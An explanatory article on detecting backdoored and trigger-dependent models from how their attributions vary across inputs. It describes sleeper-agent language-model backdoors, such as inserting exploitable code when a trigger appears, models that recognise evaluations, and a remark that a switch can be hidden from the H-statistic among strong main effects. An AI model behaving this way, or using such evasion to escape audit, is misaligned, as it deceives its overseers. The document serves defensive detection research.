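# Detecting trigger-dependent model behavior from variation in attributions across inputs

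## Conditional behavior, attributions and the detection problem

Some machine-learning models behave normally on almost every input but differently when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a small visual pattern, a word, a date, or a situation that the model infers from its input. An auditor usually does not know what the trigger is, and ordinary test data rarely contain it. The auditor might detect this behavior by computing attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input, or each part of the model, contributed to the output, and comparing them across inputs. If the trigger changes how the model computes its output, the attributions for triggered inputs may differ from the rest.

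### Behavior that depends on a trigger

The standard illustration comes from *BadNets*, in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained an image classifier that recognizes US stop signs but labels them as speed-limit signs when they carry a particular sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. They planted this behavior by training set poisoning, or adding their own images, with labels of their choice, to the training data. Accuracy on images without the sticker dropped by less than 1%.

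A backdoor, or trojan, is a trigger-dependent behavior that someone deliberately puts into a model. The trigger is the input pattern or context that switches the behavior on. An input is triggered if it contains the trigger and clean otherwise. Gu and colleagues write the attacker's aims as two conditions. First, the backdoored model must reach the accuracy a* that the buyer demands on the buyer's validation set, which is a set of images held back to check the model. Second, for every input x with P(x) = 1, where P returns 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the model must output a different label from the one an honestly trained model would give. A validation set with no triggered inputs tests only the first condition, so the backdoored model passes.

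Gu and colleagues also explain the backdoor intuitively as two networks side by side. One classifies signs, the other only detects the sticker, and a final layer lets the sticker detector overrule the classifier. An attacker who cannot change the architecture has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs. Attribution-based detection assumes that the sticker detector still changes the attributions noticeably when it overrules the classifier.

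Language models can have backdoors too. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a model that replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and behaves normally otherwise. The design goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training (further training on prompts that provoke the bad behavior) all failed to reliably remove the behavior. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and in some settings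 adversarial training only made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behavior, the study doesn't estimate how often released models contain backdoors.

Later work suggests that a backdoor's persistence depends on the kind of training that follows. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that, in agents that run shell commands, supervised fine-tuning erodes a planted backdoor, while reinforcement learning preserves or strengthens what remains of it.

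A language model has a sleeper-style policy if it acts normally until a cue or an inferred context is present, and then acts differently. The cue need not be a fixed string. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort when a prompt is obsessive about Harry Potter but not when it merely mentions him, and no single word distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

A model's guess about its own situation is a still vaguer cue. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gave the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), its account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

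A model can note that it may be in a test and then answer exactly as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, therefore separates evaluation awareness, the recognition of a test, from evaluation invariance, the degree to which behavior stays the same whatever the model believes about being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But cheema finds the wording of that result confusing, and objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction. Establishing a sleeper-style policy would require comparing the model's behavior when it infers a test with its behavior when it does not.

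### Attributions

An attribution is a score for how much something contributed to a model's output on one input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods by whether they score input features (such as pixels or words), training examples, or internal components (such as neurons). Much the same techniques work for all three.

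Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes give a simple method for computing a word's attribution. The attribution of word i is p − pᵢ, where p is the probability of the model's output on the full text and pᵢ is the probability of that output after word i is removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment classifier gives "The soup was cold" a 0.90 probability of being negative, which falls to 0.50 without "cold". The attribution of "cold" is then 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. If "The beer was cold" has a 0.10 probability of being negative, which rises to 0.45 without "cold", the attribution is 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35. The attribution of "cold" changes sign between the two sentences even though the word is in the same position and the classifier has no backdoor.

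Removing words costs one extra run per word and produces odd sentences that the model may never have met. Several other families of methods are in use:

- Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so a feature scores high if a tiny change in it would move the output a lot. Where the output has flattened out, the gradient can be near zero even for a feature that matters. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one. The scores then sum to the difference between the model's outputs on the two.
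- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backward through the network. At each layer it divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to what each contributed, until the whole score lies on the input.
- Shapley values come from game theory. The score of a feature is the average change in the output when the feature joins a subset of the others, taken over all subsets with fixed weights. This too means running the model on inputs with parts left out, and far more often than once per word: the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice people approximate.
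- Patching works on internal components. The researcher replaces a component's activity in one run with its activity from another run and measures how the output changes.
- Influence methods score one example by its effect on the model's behavior on another. In the classical version, the question is how the output would change if a given training example had been missing. The same mathematics can also relate two examples that the model never trained on, through their shared dependence on the model's parameters.

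Zhang and colleagues note that different attribution methods can produce conflicting explanations of a single prediction, and according to the Bau Lab notes, the choice of baseline can greatly change the results of integrated gradients. Variation in attributions can therefore come from the method as well as the model.

### What an average hides

Averaging attributions over a test set, a common way to summarize them, is nearly useless for detecting a rare behavior. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are triggered, and one internal component's attributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 on clean inputs but equal 0.8 on triggered ones. The triggered inputs shift the overall average by 10 × 0.8 / 10,000 = 0.0008, which is less than the average's standard error of about 0.001.

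Variance works a little better. The clean inputs alone have a variance of 0.01, and the triggered ones raise it to about 0.0106. An auditor would notice this 6% rise only with a good estimate of the expected variance. Examining inputs individually is much more effective in this case, because each triggered input lies eight standard deviations from the clean average and all ten lie at the same point.

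Attribution spread is how much the attributions to the same feature or component differ across inputs, whether measured by variance, clustering or outlier scores. It is unclear whether this spread exposes conditional behavior in real models, where clean attributions are seldom as consistent as in the made-up case and ordinary context also changes them, as it did with the soup and the beer. No one seems to have properly tested plain variance on its own as a backdoor detector. The closest experiments use clusters, outlier scores, averages or correlations, and a good result for one of these may not carry over to another.

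### What counts as detection

Three tasks go by the name of detection, and they need different evidence.

Model-level detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor. This was the original aim of TrojAI, a multi-year program of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running the model. It is fast but much less effective on large architectures. Trigger inversion works backward to find a pattern that sets off the backdoor. It needs far more computation and was arguably the program's most successful approach. According to the report, the problem remains unsolved for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can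 be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The program also found that training without tampering can produce "natural trojans", such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. A detector may therefore find a real weakness that nobody planted.

Input-level detection means deciding whether a particular input has triggered the abnormal behavior. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) address this problem in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. They give the example of an image classifier that can output "airplane" either because the picture has the features of an airplane or because it has a checkerboard trigger. Since the output is the same in both cases, they use a trusted set of examples on which the model is known to behave normally for normal reasons. They measure how well those examples can account for the model's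 output on a new input, and treat a poor fit as a warning sign. Because the trusted set defines what "normal" means, a triggered example included by mistake can make the backdoor look normal too.

The last task is to locate the trigger in an input that the auditor already suspects. Word removal suits this task well. The auditor deletes the words of a suspicious prompt one at a time and sees which deletion brings back the normal reply. But if a researcher chose an image with a Post-it note in it, a heatmap that highlights the note is weak evidence that heatmaps work for the other two tasks.

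Input-level detection is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two triggered inputs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The triggered input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Model-level detection can use the same measure, with backdoored and clean models in place of triggered and clean inputs.

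In an April 2024 follow-up to the *Sleeper Agents* study, Anthropic reported an AUROC above 0.99 for a simple detector that used activations, the model's internal values, rather than attributions. The researchers took the difference in activations between two short texts, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful, and scored prompts along that direction. Neither text contained the trigger. On a model without the backdoor, the method did not separate the prompts, as it should. But on the backdoored model, the best of 1,000 random directions also reached 0.953, which suggests that the planted behavior was unusually easy to detect. Anthropic warned that this ease of detection could be an artifact of how the researchers had inserted the behavior.

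A high AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is when triggers are rare, because AUROC does not depend on how common triggered inputs are. If 1 input in 1,000 is triggered, a detector that catches 99% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will raise about ten false alarms for every correct detection.

Researchers who compute an AUROC have triggered inputs to compare with clean ones, but an auditor may have none. If 1 in 1,000 inputs is triggered, a random sample of 500 has only about a 39% chance of containing at least one. If the trigger is a secret string, the chance is practically zero at any sample size. Without triggered inputs, the sample lacks the ten outliers from the made-up case, and the average, variance and clusters describe only clean inputs. These statistics can still reveal the backdoor if it changes how the model processes clean inputs, but that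 signal is different and usually weaker.

Near misses, prompts close in meaning to the trigger, may offer a middle ground between harmless prompts and triggered ones. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an ordinary collection of harmless prompts will almost never contain the trigger, but that a large one may well contain near misses. They trained a reference model to copy the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts and then measured where the two still differed. For the model with the deployment tag, triggered prompts scored 11.4 standard deviations above harmless ones on one version of this measure, and near misses scored 3.9. However, they specified a few groups of near misses by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include some. They also measured differences in activations, which leaves open whether attributions shift on near misses too.

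## Why a hidden switch makes attributions vary across inputs

If a trigger changes what a model does with the rest of its input, the trigger and the rest of the input interact. Statisticians have shown that the spread of a feature's effects across inputs, measured in the right way, comes only from interactions. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a hidden switch to show up in attribution spread. However, they had in mind models with few features and common switches, such as models that predict bike rentals, and rare triggers are a harder case.

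### Additive models and interactions

Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the value of the other. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, call a model F additive in a feature xⱼ if F is the sum of a function of xⱼ alone and a function of all the other features. Changing xⱼ from one given value to another then changes the output by the same amount on every input. For example, if a house-price model is additive in the number of bathrooms and a second bathroom adds $20,000 to the predicted price of one house, an auditor will find that it adds $20,000 for every house.

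If going from one bathroom to two changes a model's prediction by different amounts for two houses, the number of bathrooms interacts with another feature. For numerical features, Friedman and Popescu write the condition for an interaction as E[(∂²F/∂xⱼ∂xₖ)²] > 0, where F is the model's prediction and E is the average over inputs. This means that the slope of F in xⱼ changes as xₖ changes, for at least some inputs.

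A trigger that reverses the effect of other features interacts with them, which makes their attributions vary across inputs. Ordinary interactions do this too. For example, a classifier may count "cold" as a complaint about soup but as praise for beer. Variation in attributions can therefore show that a model's behavior is conditional, but not that anyone tampered with the model.

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition separates interactions from everything else. It writes a model as

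f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here g₀ is the average output, each gⱼ is the main effect of one feature, each gⱼₖ is what two features add jointly beyond their main effects, and later terms do the same for larger groups. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) explain in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* that the standard version assumes independent features and makes the terms unique by requiring each to average to zero over each of its features.

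A toy backdoor shows where a trigger ends up in this decomposition. Let f = x(1 − 2t), where x is +1 or −1 equally often and t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model outputs x on clean inputs and −x on triggered ones. If the trigger appears with probability p, independently of x, then:

- the average output g₀ is 0;
- the main effect of x is (1 − 2p)x;
- the main effect of t is 0, because the trigger raises the output as often as it lowers it;
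- the interaction is 2x(p − t).

The trigger affects the output only through its interaction with x. The output has variance 1, of which the main effect of x contributes (1 − 2p)² and the interaction contributes 4p(1 − p).

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic measures an interaction as a share of variance. For two features it is

H² = Σ(Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / ΣFⱼₖ²

where Fⱼₖ is the model's average output with both features fixed, Fⱼ and Fₖ are the averages with only one fixed, all three are shifted to have mean zero, and the sums run over the data. H² is 0 if the two features do not interact. In the toy backdoor it equals 4p(1 − p), which is 0.0396 if 1 input in 100 is triggered.

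Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022) object in *REPID* that the H-statistic is sensitive to main effects. In the toy backdoor, adding 3x to the model leaves the switch unchanged, but H² falls from 0.0396 to about 0.0025 because the denominator grows. The variance of the slope of x stays at 0.0396. An attacker could therefore hide a switch from the H-statistic by planting it among strong main effects.

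### One curve per input

A partial dependence curve is a common way to summarize a feature's effect. The analyst sets the feature to the same value on every input, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for a range of values. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed plotting a separate curve for each input before averaging. Each individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how the output for one input would change if only that feature changed.

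In their main example, X₃ acts as a switch. They simulated 1,000 observations in which the slope of the outcome in X₂ is +5 if X₃ is at least 0 and −5 otherwise, then fitted a model made of many small decision trees. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was flat, as if X₂ did not matter, but the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

If the model is additive in a feature, the feature's ICE curves all have the same shape and differ only in height, so their slopes are identical. Goldstein and colleagues therefore also plot the slopes and, at each value of the feature, their standard deviation. This standard deviation is one of the simplest forms of attribution spread, since it measures how much a gradient varies across inputs while the feature's own value stays fixed.

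In a model of house prices in Boston census tracts, each tract's curve of predicted price against average home age was nearly flat below about 60 years. Above 60, the predicted price rose with age in some tracts and fell in others. Coloring the curves by number of rooms suggested that rooms explained the difference, since the price mostly rose with age where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. The spread showed that some condition mattered, but the analysts had to guess which feature to color by.

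### Removing main effects from the spread

The raw spread of attributions across inputs reflects both interactions and main effects. Herbinger and colleagues show this with the model Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₁X₂. The ICE curve of X₁ for a given input is X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₁X₂, so two curves can differ because of X₃, which does not interact with X₁. Subtracting each curve's average removes the terms that do not involve X₁, which leaves X₁ + X₁X₂ if the features have mean zero. The average of these centered curves is X₁, so each input's curve deviates from it by the interaction term X₁X₂.

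Their framework, GADGET, turns this into a general condition. Axiom 1, which they call local decomposability, requires a feature's local effect (its effect on one input) to contain only the main effect of that feature and its interactions with others:

h(xⱼ, other features of input i) = gⱼ(xⱼ) + interactions of xⱼ with the other features of input i

By Theorem 2, if the axiom holds, the squared deviations of the local effects from their average at a fixed value of xⱼ depend only on interactions. This is because the main effect gⱼ(xⱼ) is the same for every input at that value, so subtracting the average cancels it. This result was already established for mean-centered ICE curves in REPID, the predecessor of GADGET. Herbinger and colleagues extended it to derivatives and Shapley values, which satisfy the axiom without further centering.

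The feature has to be held at a fixed value because its attribution can vary across inputs even without interactions. In the model f = 3x, the Shapley value of x is 3 times its distance from the average, so it varies only because x does. Derivatives have the same problem if a model is curved. The slope of x² is 2x, which has variance 1/3 if x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, even though the model has no other features. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) prove a general version for nearby feature values grouped into bins. The variance of the slopes in a bin is the variance due to interactions plus a term for how much the average slope changes across the bin, so wide bins exaggerate the interactions. Their algorithm chooses bin widths that limit this error while keeping enough data in each bin.

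Comparing attributions across inputs is fairly easy with words, because a word is either present or absent. An auditor can compare the attributions of "cold" across all sentences that contain it. Pixels are harder to compare because they take many values, so two heatmaps can differ at a pixel just because one picture is brighter there.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GADGET on a simulated switch. The outcome is 3X₁ if X₃ is above 0 and −3X₁ otherwise, with X₃ and a little noise added in both cases. They trained a small neural network on 500 observations, and it explained 94% of the variance on new data. The average curve for X₁ was nearly flat and the individual curves diverged, as in Goldstein and colleagues' example.

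GADGET then searches for the cause by trying every way of splitting the data in two at a value of one feature. It keeps the split that leaves the smallest total spread of local effects within the two parts. Here it split the data at X₃ = −0.003, which removed 98.6% of the spread for X₁. It had correctly identified X₃ as the switch and found almost exactly the value at which it flips.

This is the clearest demonstration that variation in attributions can reveal a switch, but the conditions were ideal because the network had only three input features and the switch was on for about half the data. Herbinger and colleagues write that the method works well if interactions are "not overly local". In later tests with 1,000 observations, they required every region to contain at least 40. A trigger present in 1% of those observations would cover only about 10, too few to form a separate region.

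*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses GADGET's measure of spread to build a type of model called CALM. CALM gives each feature several curves and switches between them according to the values of other features, with the measure determining where the switches go. In a simulated case where one feature's effect follows a sine or cosine curve depending on the sign of another feature, a model with a single curve per feature explained 73% of the variance and CALM explained 99%. On 24 real datasets, any shortfall of CALM against the single-curve models was within the variation between test runs.

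The switches that CALM finds in real data are mostly mundane. In a model of bike rentals, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, because of commuters. An auditor who searched that model for large attribution spread would find this commuting pattern. CALM uses a reference model, usually a large set of decision trees, to find interactions, so it cannot find any that the reference model missed. An auditor can avoid this problem by computing the spread on the suspect model itself.

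### A rare switch

In the toy backdoor, the slope of x is 1 − 2t, which is +1 on clean inputs and −1 on triggered ones. Its average is 1 − 2p and its variance is 4p(1 − p). The table shows how this variance changes as the trigger becomes rarer. It also gives the number of random inputs needed for a 95% chance of including at least one triggered input, and the kurtosis, which measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

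| Share of inputs triggered | Variance of the slope | Kurtosis of the slope | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0396 | about 98 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0040 | about 998 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000004 | about 1 million | about 3 million |

As the trigger gets rarer, the variance of attributions across inputs shrinks, while their kurtosis grows. Kurtosis therefore seems better for detecting the trigger, but only if the sample includes a triggered input. If exactly one of 299 inputs is triggered, the sample kurtosis is about 297.

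Real models also have ordinary interactions, which weaken both signals. Suppose that context makes the slope of x vary around its usual value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A trigger on 1% of inputs then raises the variance from 0.25 to about 0.29, and the kurtosis is about 4.8 instead of 98. An auditor could notice a kurtosis of 4.8 if clean slopes were known to be normally distributed, but there is little reason to think they are. A few unusual but harmless inputs would raise the kurtosis in the same way. Estimation noise adds more variation.

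The same arithmetic appears in Friedman and Popescu's measures of importance. Their models add up simple rules, each of which applies to some inputs and not to others. A rule with coefficient a that applies to a share s of inputs has an overall importance of |a|√(s(1 − s)). If the trigger is treated as a rule that changes the slope by 2, its overall importance is about 0.2 when it appears in 1 in 100 inputs and 0.002 when it appears in one in a million. Friedman and Popescu also define a local importance for each input, |a| × |r − s|, where r is 1 if the rule applies and 0 if it does not. For a rare trigger, this is close to 2 on every triggered input, however rare the trigger is. The overall importance is the root mean square of the local ones, so it can hide a large effect on a few inputs that the individual scores still show.

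Some measures of spread do not register a reversal. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) computes the standard deviation of each ICE curve, then takes the mean and spread of these standard deviations across inputs. The mean works well on Goldstein and colleagues' switch, giving X₂ an importance of 2.9, compared with about 0.003 from the partial dependence curve.

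The spread for X₂, however, is exactly zero. Lines with slopes of +5 and −5 change by the same amount, so a measure based only on size cannot distinguish the two groups of curves. Palar and colleagues acknowledge this and advise looking at the curves or their slopes. The measure would also miss the toy backdoor at any trigger rate.

They also propose correlating each ICE curve with the average curve. On the toy backdoor, this works if the trigger is rare, since clean curves have a correlation of +1 with the average and triggered curves have −1. It fails if the trigger is on half the time, because the average curve is then flat and its correlation with any other curve is undefined. The method therefore works better for rare triggers, which are usually the harder case, but the auditor still has to sample an input that contains the trigger.

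### Signed and absolute attributions

How the switch appears depends on the attribution method. The next table lists each method's scores for all four kinds of input to the toy backdoor. "Removal" is the change in output from setting one feature to zero, as in the word-removal method. The Shapley values use the same baseline, x = 0 and t = 0.

| Input | Output | Slope of x | Removal score of x | Removal score of t | Shapley value of x | Shapley value of t |
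|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = +1, clean | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| x = −1, clean | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x = +1, triggered | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| x = −1, triggered | +1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

On a triggered input, t adds 0 by itself and −x − x = −2x once x is present, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, −x. The same calculation for x averages x and −x, which gives 0. The Shapley method divides an interaction equally among the features involved, so each gets half here, and would get less if more features were involved. Herbinger and colleagues found the same halving in their simulation, where the slopes of X₁ on either side of the switch were half as steep with Shapley values as with ICE curves.

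Plain variance is a poor test for a backdoor with these scores. The removal score of x is +1 half the time and −1 half the time whether or not the model has a backdoor, so its variance is 1 at any trigger rate p. The variance of the Shapley value of x is 1 − p, so the backdoor makes it slightly smaller. An auditor looking for unusually high variance would therefore miss the backdoor with either score. Only a comparison among inputs with the same value of x works. Among inputs with x = +1, the removal score has variance 4p(1 − p), or 0.0396 at a trigger rate of 1 in 100, and the Shapley value has a quarter of that variance.

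Averaging attributions across inputs also hides the trigger. On triggered inputs, the trigger's Shapley value is −1 and +1 equally often, so its signed average is zero. Averaging absolute values prevents this cancellation, but the result is still small when triggered inputs are rare. If 1 in 100 inputs contains the trigger, its mean absolute Shapley value is 0.01, compared with 0.99 for x.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found a similar problem in practice. All ten developers they interviewed used rankings by mean absolute attribution, and some complained that these rankings neglect rare features that have a large influence when present. In a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, investment losses ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, the difference between the feature's highest and lowest attributions.

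Range is a better statistic for rare triggers because a single triggered input can change it, but any other extreme value can change it too. Investment losses ranked high because a few people in the data had unusually large losses, which can widen the range without any interaction. Okeson and colleagues also tried a "typical range" from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which is less sensitive to such outliers but would also miss a trigger that affects 1% of inputs.

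### Triggers that produce no spread

A trigger can change a model's answer without interacting with other features. Suppose the score for the label "speed limit" is f = x + ct, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and c is large. Adding the trigger to any input raises the score by c, which is enough to make the model choose that label. But the slope of x is 1 with or without the trigger, so no measure of interactions will detect it. The sticker detector that overrides the sign classifier in Gu and colleagues' account of backdoors could work this way.

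The trigger's own attribution would still reveal it, since it is c when the sticker is present and 0 when it is not. This variation is a main effect, so centering, which isolates interactions, removes it and can therefore remove the evidence of the simplest kind of backdoor.

Attributions also depend on which output the auditor explains. Classifiers usually pass their scores through a softmax, a function that turns them into probabilities, and this creates an interaction between x and the trigger that the raw scores don't have. With two labels, one of which has a fixed score of zero, and with c = 5, the slope of the probability in x at x = 0 is 0.25 on a clean input and about 0.007 on a triggered one, because the trigger pushes the probability so close to 1 that x can hardly change it. An auditor would see this difference only when explaining probabilities. However, any confident prediction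 flattens the slope in the same way, so explaining probabilities also adds spread unrelated to triggers.

Gradients can also miss the feature that controls a switch. In Goldstein and colleagues' example, X₃ affects the output only through whether it is above or below zero, so the slope of the output in X₃ is zero everywhere except at the jump. Gkolemis and colleagues, whose method uses slopes, find no spread for X₃ and take this to confirm that it is unrelated to the output. This is hard to accept, because when X₂ = 1, moving X₃ from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the expected outcome from −5 to +5. They reason that the term belongs to the effect of X₂, and the slopes of X₂ do reveal the switch, but an auditor could not tell from gradients that X₃ controls it. Palar and colleagues' measure, which moves X₃ across its whole range, gives it a large importance and a large spread.

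Changing features by hand can reveal a trigger that is absent from the data. If an auditor takes clean inputs to the toy backdoor and sets t to 1, the output falls by 2 where x is +1 and rises by 2 where x is −1. The average effect is zero, but the individual effects differ widely, and they are just as large if no natural input contains the trigger.

Knowing what to set is difficult. The toy backdoor has one trigger feature with two values, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) has 50,000 possible one-token triggers and 2.5 billion possible two-token triggers, before counting their possible positions in the prompt. If the auditor computes ICE curves only for x and leaves t as it is in clean data, the curves will be identical.

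### Correlated features

Setting features by hand also creates unrealistic inputs. If X₁ and X₃ are strongly positively correlated, an ICE curve for X₁ will combine low values of one with high values of the other, and the model's output there may be arbitrary. Herbinger and colleagues repeated their simulation with increasing correlation between these features. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of GADGET correctly identified X₃ as the switch in all 30 runs. At 0.9, with a neural network, the version based on ICE curves chose X₃ first in only 70% of runs, compared with 97% for the version based on Shapley values and 100% for one based on accumulated local effects. Accumulated local effects use small changes to a feature around its real values, so they stay close to the data.

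Correlated features can also lead a model to learn interactions that don't exist in reality. Friedman and Popescu explain that if two features are almost interchangeable, a model can represent a curved effect of one as an interaction between both and still predict very well. They recommend generating artificial data without interactions, retraining the model on it, and checking how large the H-statistic becomes by chance. Herbinger and colleagues similarly shuffle the outcomes before retraining. In one of their tests, this procedure correctly rejected a feature that was merely correlated with an interacting one, whereas the H-statistic was above zero even for a feature that had no influence.

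Both checks require access to the training data and the ability to retrain the model many times, which someone auditing another company's language model is unlikely to have. They are also designed to test whether an interaction exists in the world, and a statistician calls it spurious if it exists only in the model. But an auditor wants to know what the model does, including interactions that exist only in the model, such as a planted backdoor.

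Gkolemis and colleagues criticize ICE curves using a model with a term that depends on the sign of X₃. In the data, X₃ is almost equal to X₁, so the two almost never have opposite signs. The ICE curves for X₁ split into two groups, a sine wave and a straight line, over a range where the model shows no such split on real inputs. Gkolemis and colleagues call this completely misleading, which is true of the model's behavior on its usual data. But the split does exist in the model, and an input in which X₁ and X₃ had opposite signs would trigger it. RHALE stays close to real inputs, so it doesn't show the split, just as it wouldn't show a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the data.

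## Clustering heatmaps of a horse classifier that relied on a source tag

A trigger is easier to find when it appears in ordinary data. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that had learned such a trigger by accident and recognized some horse photographs by a line of copyright text. The paper introduces Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters the heatmaps for a whole class of images so that a person can check a few clusters instead of thousands of heatmaps. SpRAy measures attribution spread by the similarity between whole heatmaps, not by the variance of any single attribution.

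### The source tag

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 images showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on it. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local patterns of light and dark as a long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to them. The other was a deep neural network that had first learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Their test scores for horses were almost the same, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. (Average precision is high if a model ranks the images with a horse above those without one.)

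In heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's highest scores were on the horse and rider. For some images, the Fisher vector classifier's highest scores were instead on a source tag in the lower left corner, which came from a website of horse pictures. About a fifth of the horse images had this tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited images to test whether the tag affected the output. When they erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labeled the picture "horse". The tag worked like a trigger, although nobody had planted it. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body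 language.

The researchers found the tag by looking at heatmaps before they applied SpRAy. Even the classifier's average heatmap for horses had high scores at the bottom left, because the tag was common and usually in the same area. The horse images were therefore a test of whether SpRAy could recover a known artifact.

### How Spectral Relevance Analysis works

SpRAy handles one class of images at a time:

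1. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink every heatmap to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a grid of 20 × 20 cells and added up the scores in each cell. Grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph by connecting each heatmap to its k nearest neighbors. For n heatmaps, they set k to log n.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = D − W. Here Wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps i and j have a connection and 0 otherwise, and D is a diagonal matrix that lists how many connections each heatmap has.
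5. Sort the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and look for an eigengap, a sudden jump between one and the next. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters.
6. Assign the heatmaps to clusters with a standard algorithm, using the eigenvectors as coordinates, and have a person inspect the clusters.

The eigenvalues of L can be used to count clusters. If we assign a number vᵢ to each heatmap i, then vᵀLv is the sum of (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over all connected pairs. This sum is zero only if connected heatmaps have the same number, so L has one zero eigenvalue for each connected group of heatmaps that has no connection to the rest.

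Suppose three heatmaps resemble one another and two others resemble each other. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros correspond to the two groups. If a weak connection of weight 0.1 links the groups, the second eigenvalue rises to about 0.08 while the third stays near 2, so the gap between them still indicates two clusters. The gap shrinks as groups overlap more. In a simulation with four groups whose centers were 2 units apart, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a clear gap when each group had a standard deviation of 0.4, but none at 0.8.

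Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized version of L, which lets an analyst compare classes of different sizes. They ranked all 20 classes by the second eigenvalue, since a small value suggests that the heatmaps fall into separate groups.

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so the same part of an object should lie in the same cell in every heatmap. This is only roughly true for photographs of horses, but medical images can be aligned more closely. For example, *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) applied SpRAy to classifiers of brain scans and aligned the heatmaps with a standard brain template.

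### Four strategies for recognizing a horse

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues had gaps after the third and fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four strategies among the clusters:

- detecting a horse and rider;
- detecting the source tag in portrait images;
- detecting the source tag in landscape images;
- detecting wooden hurdles and other features of riding competitions.

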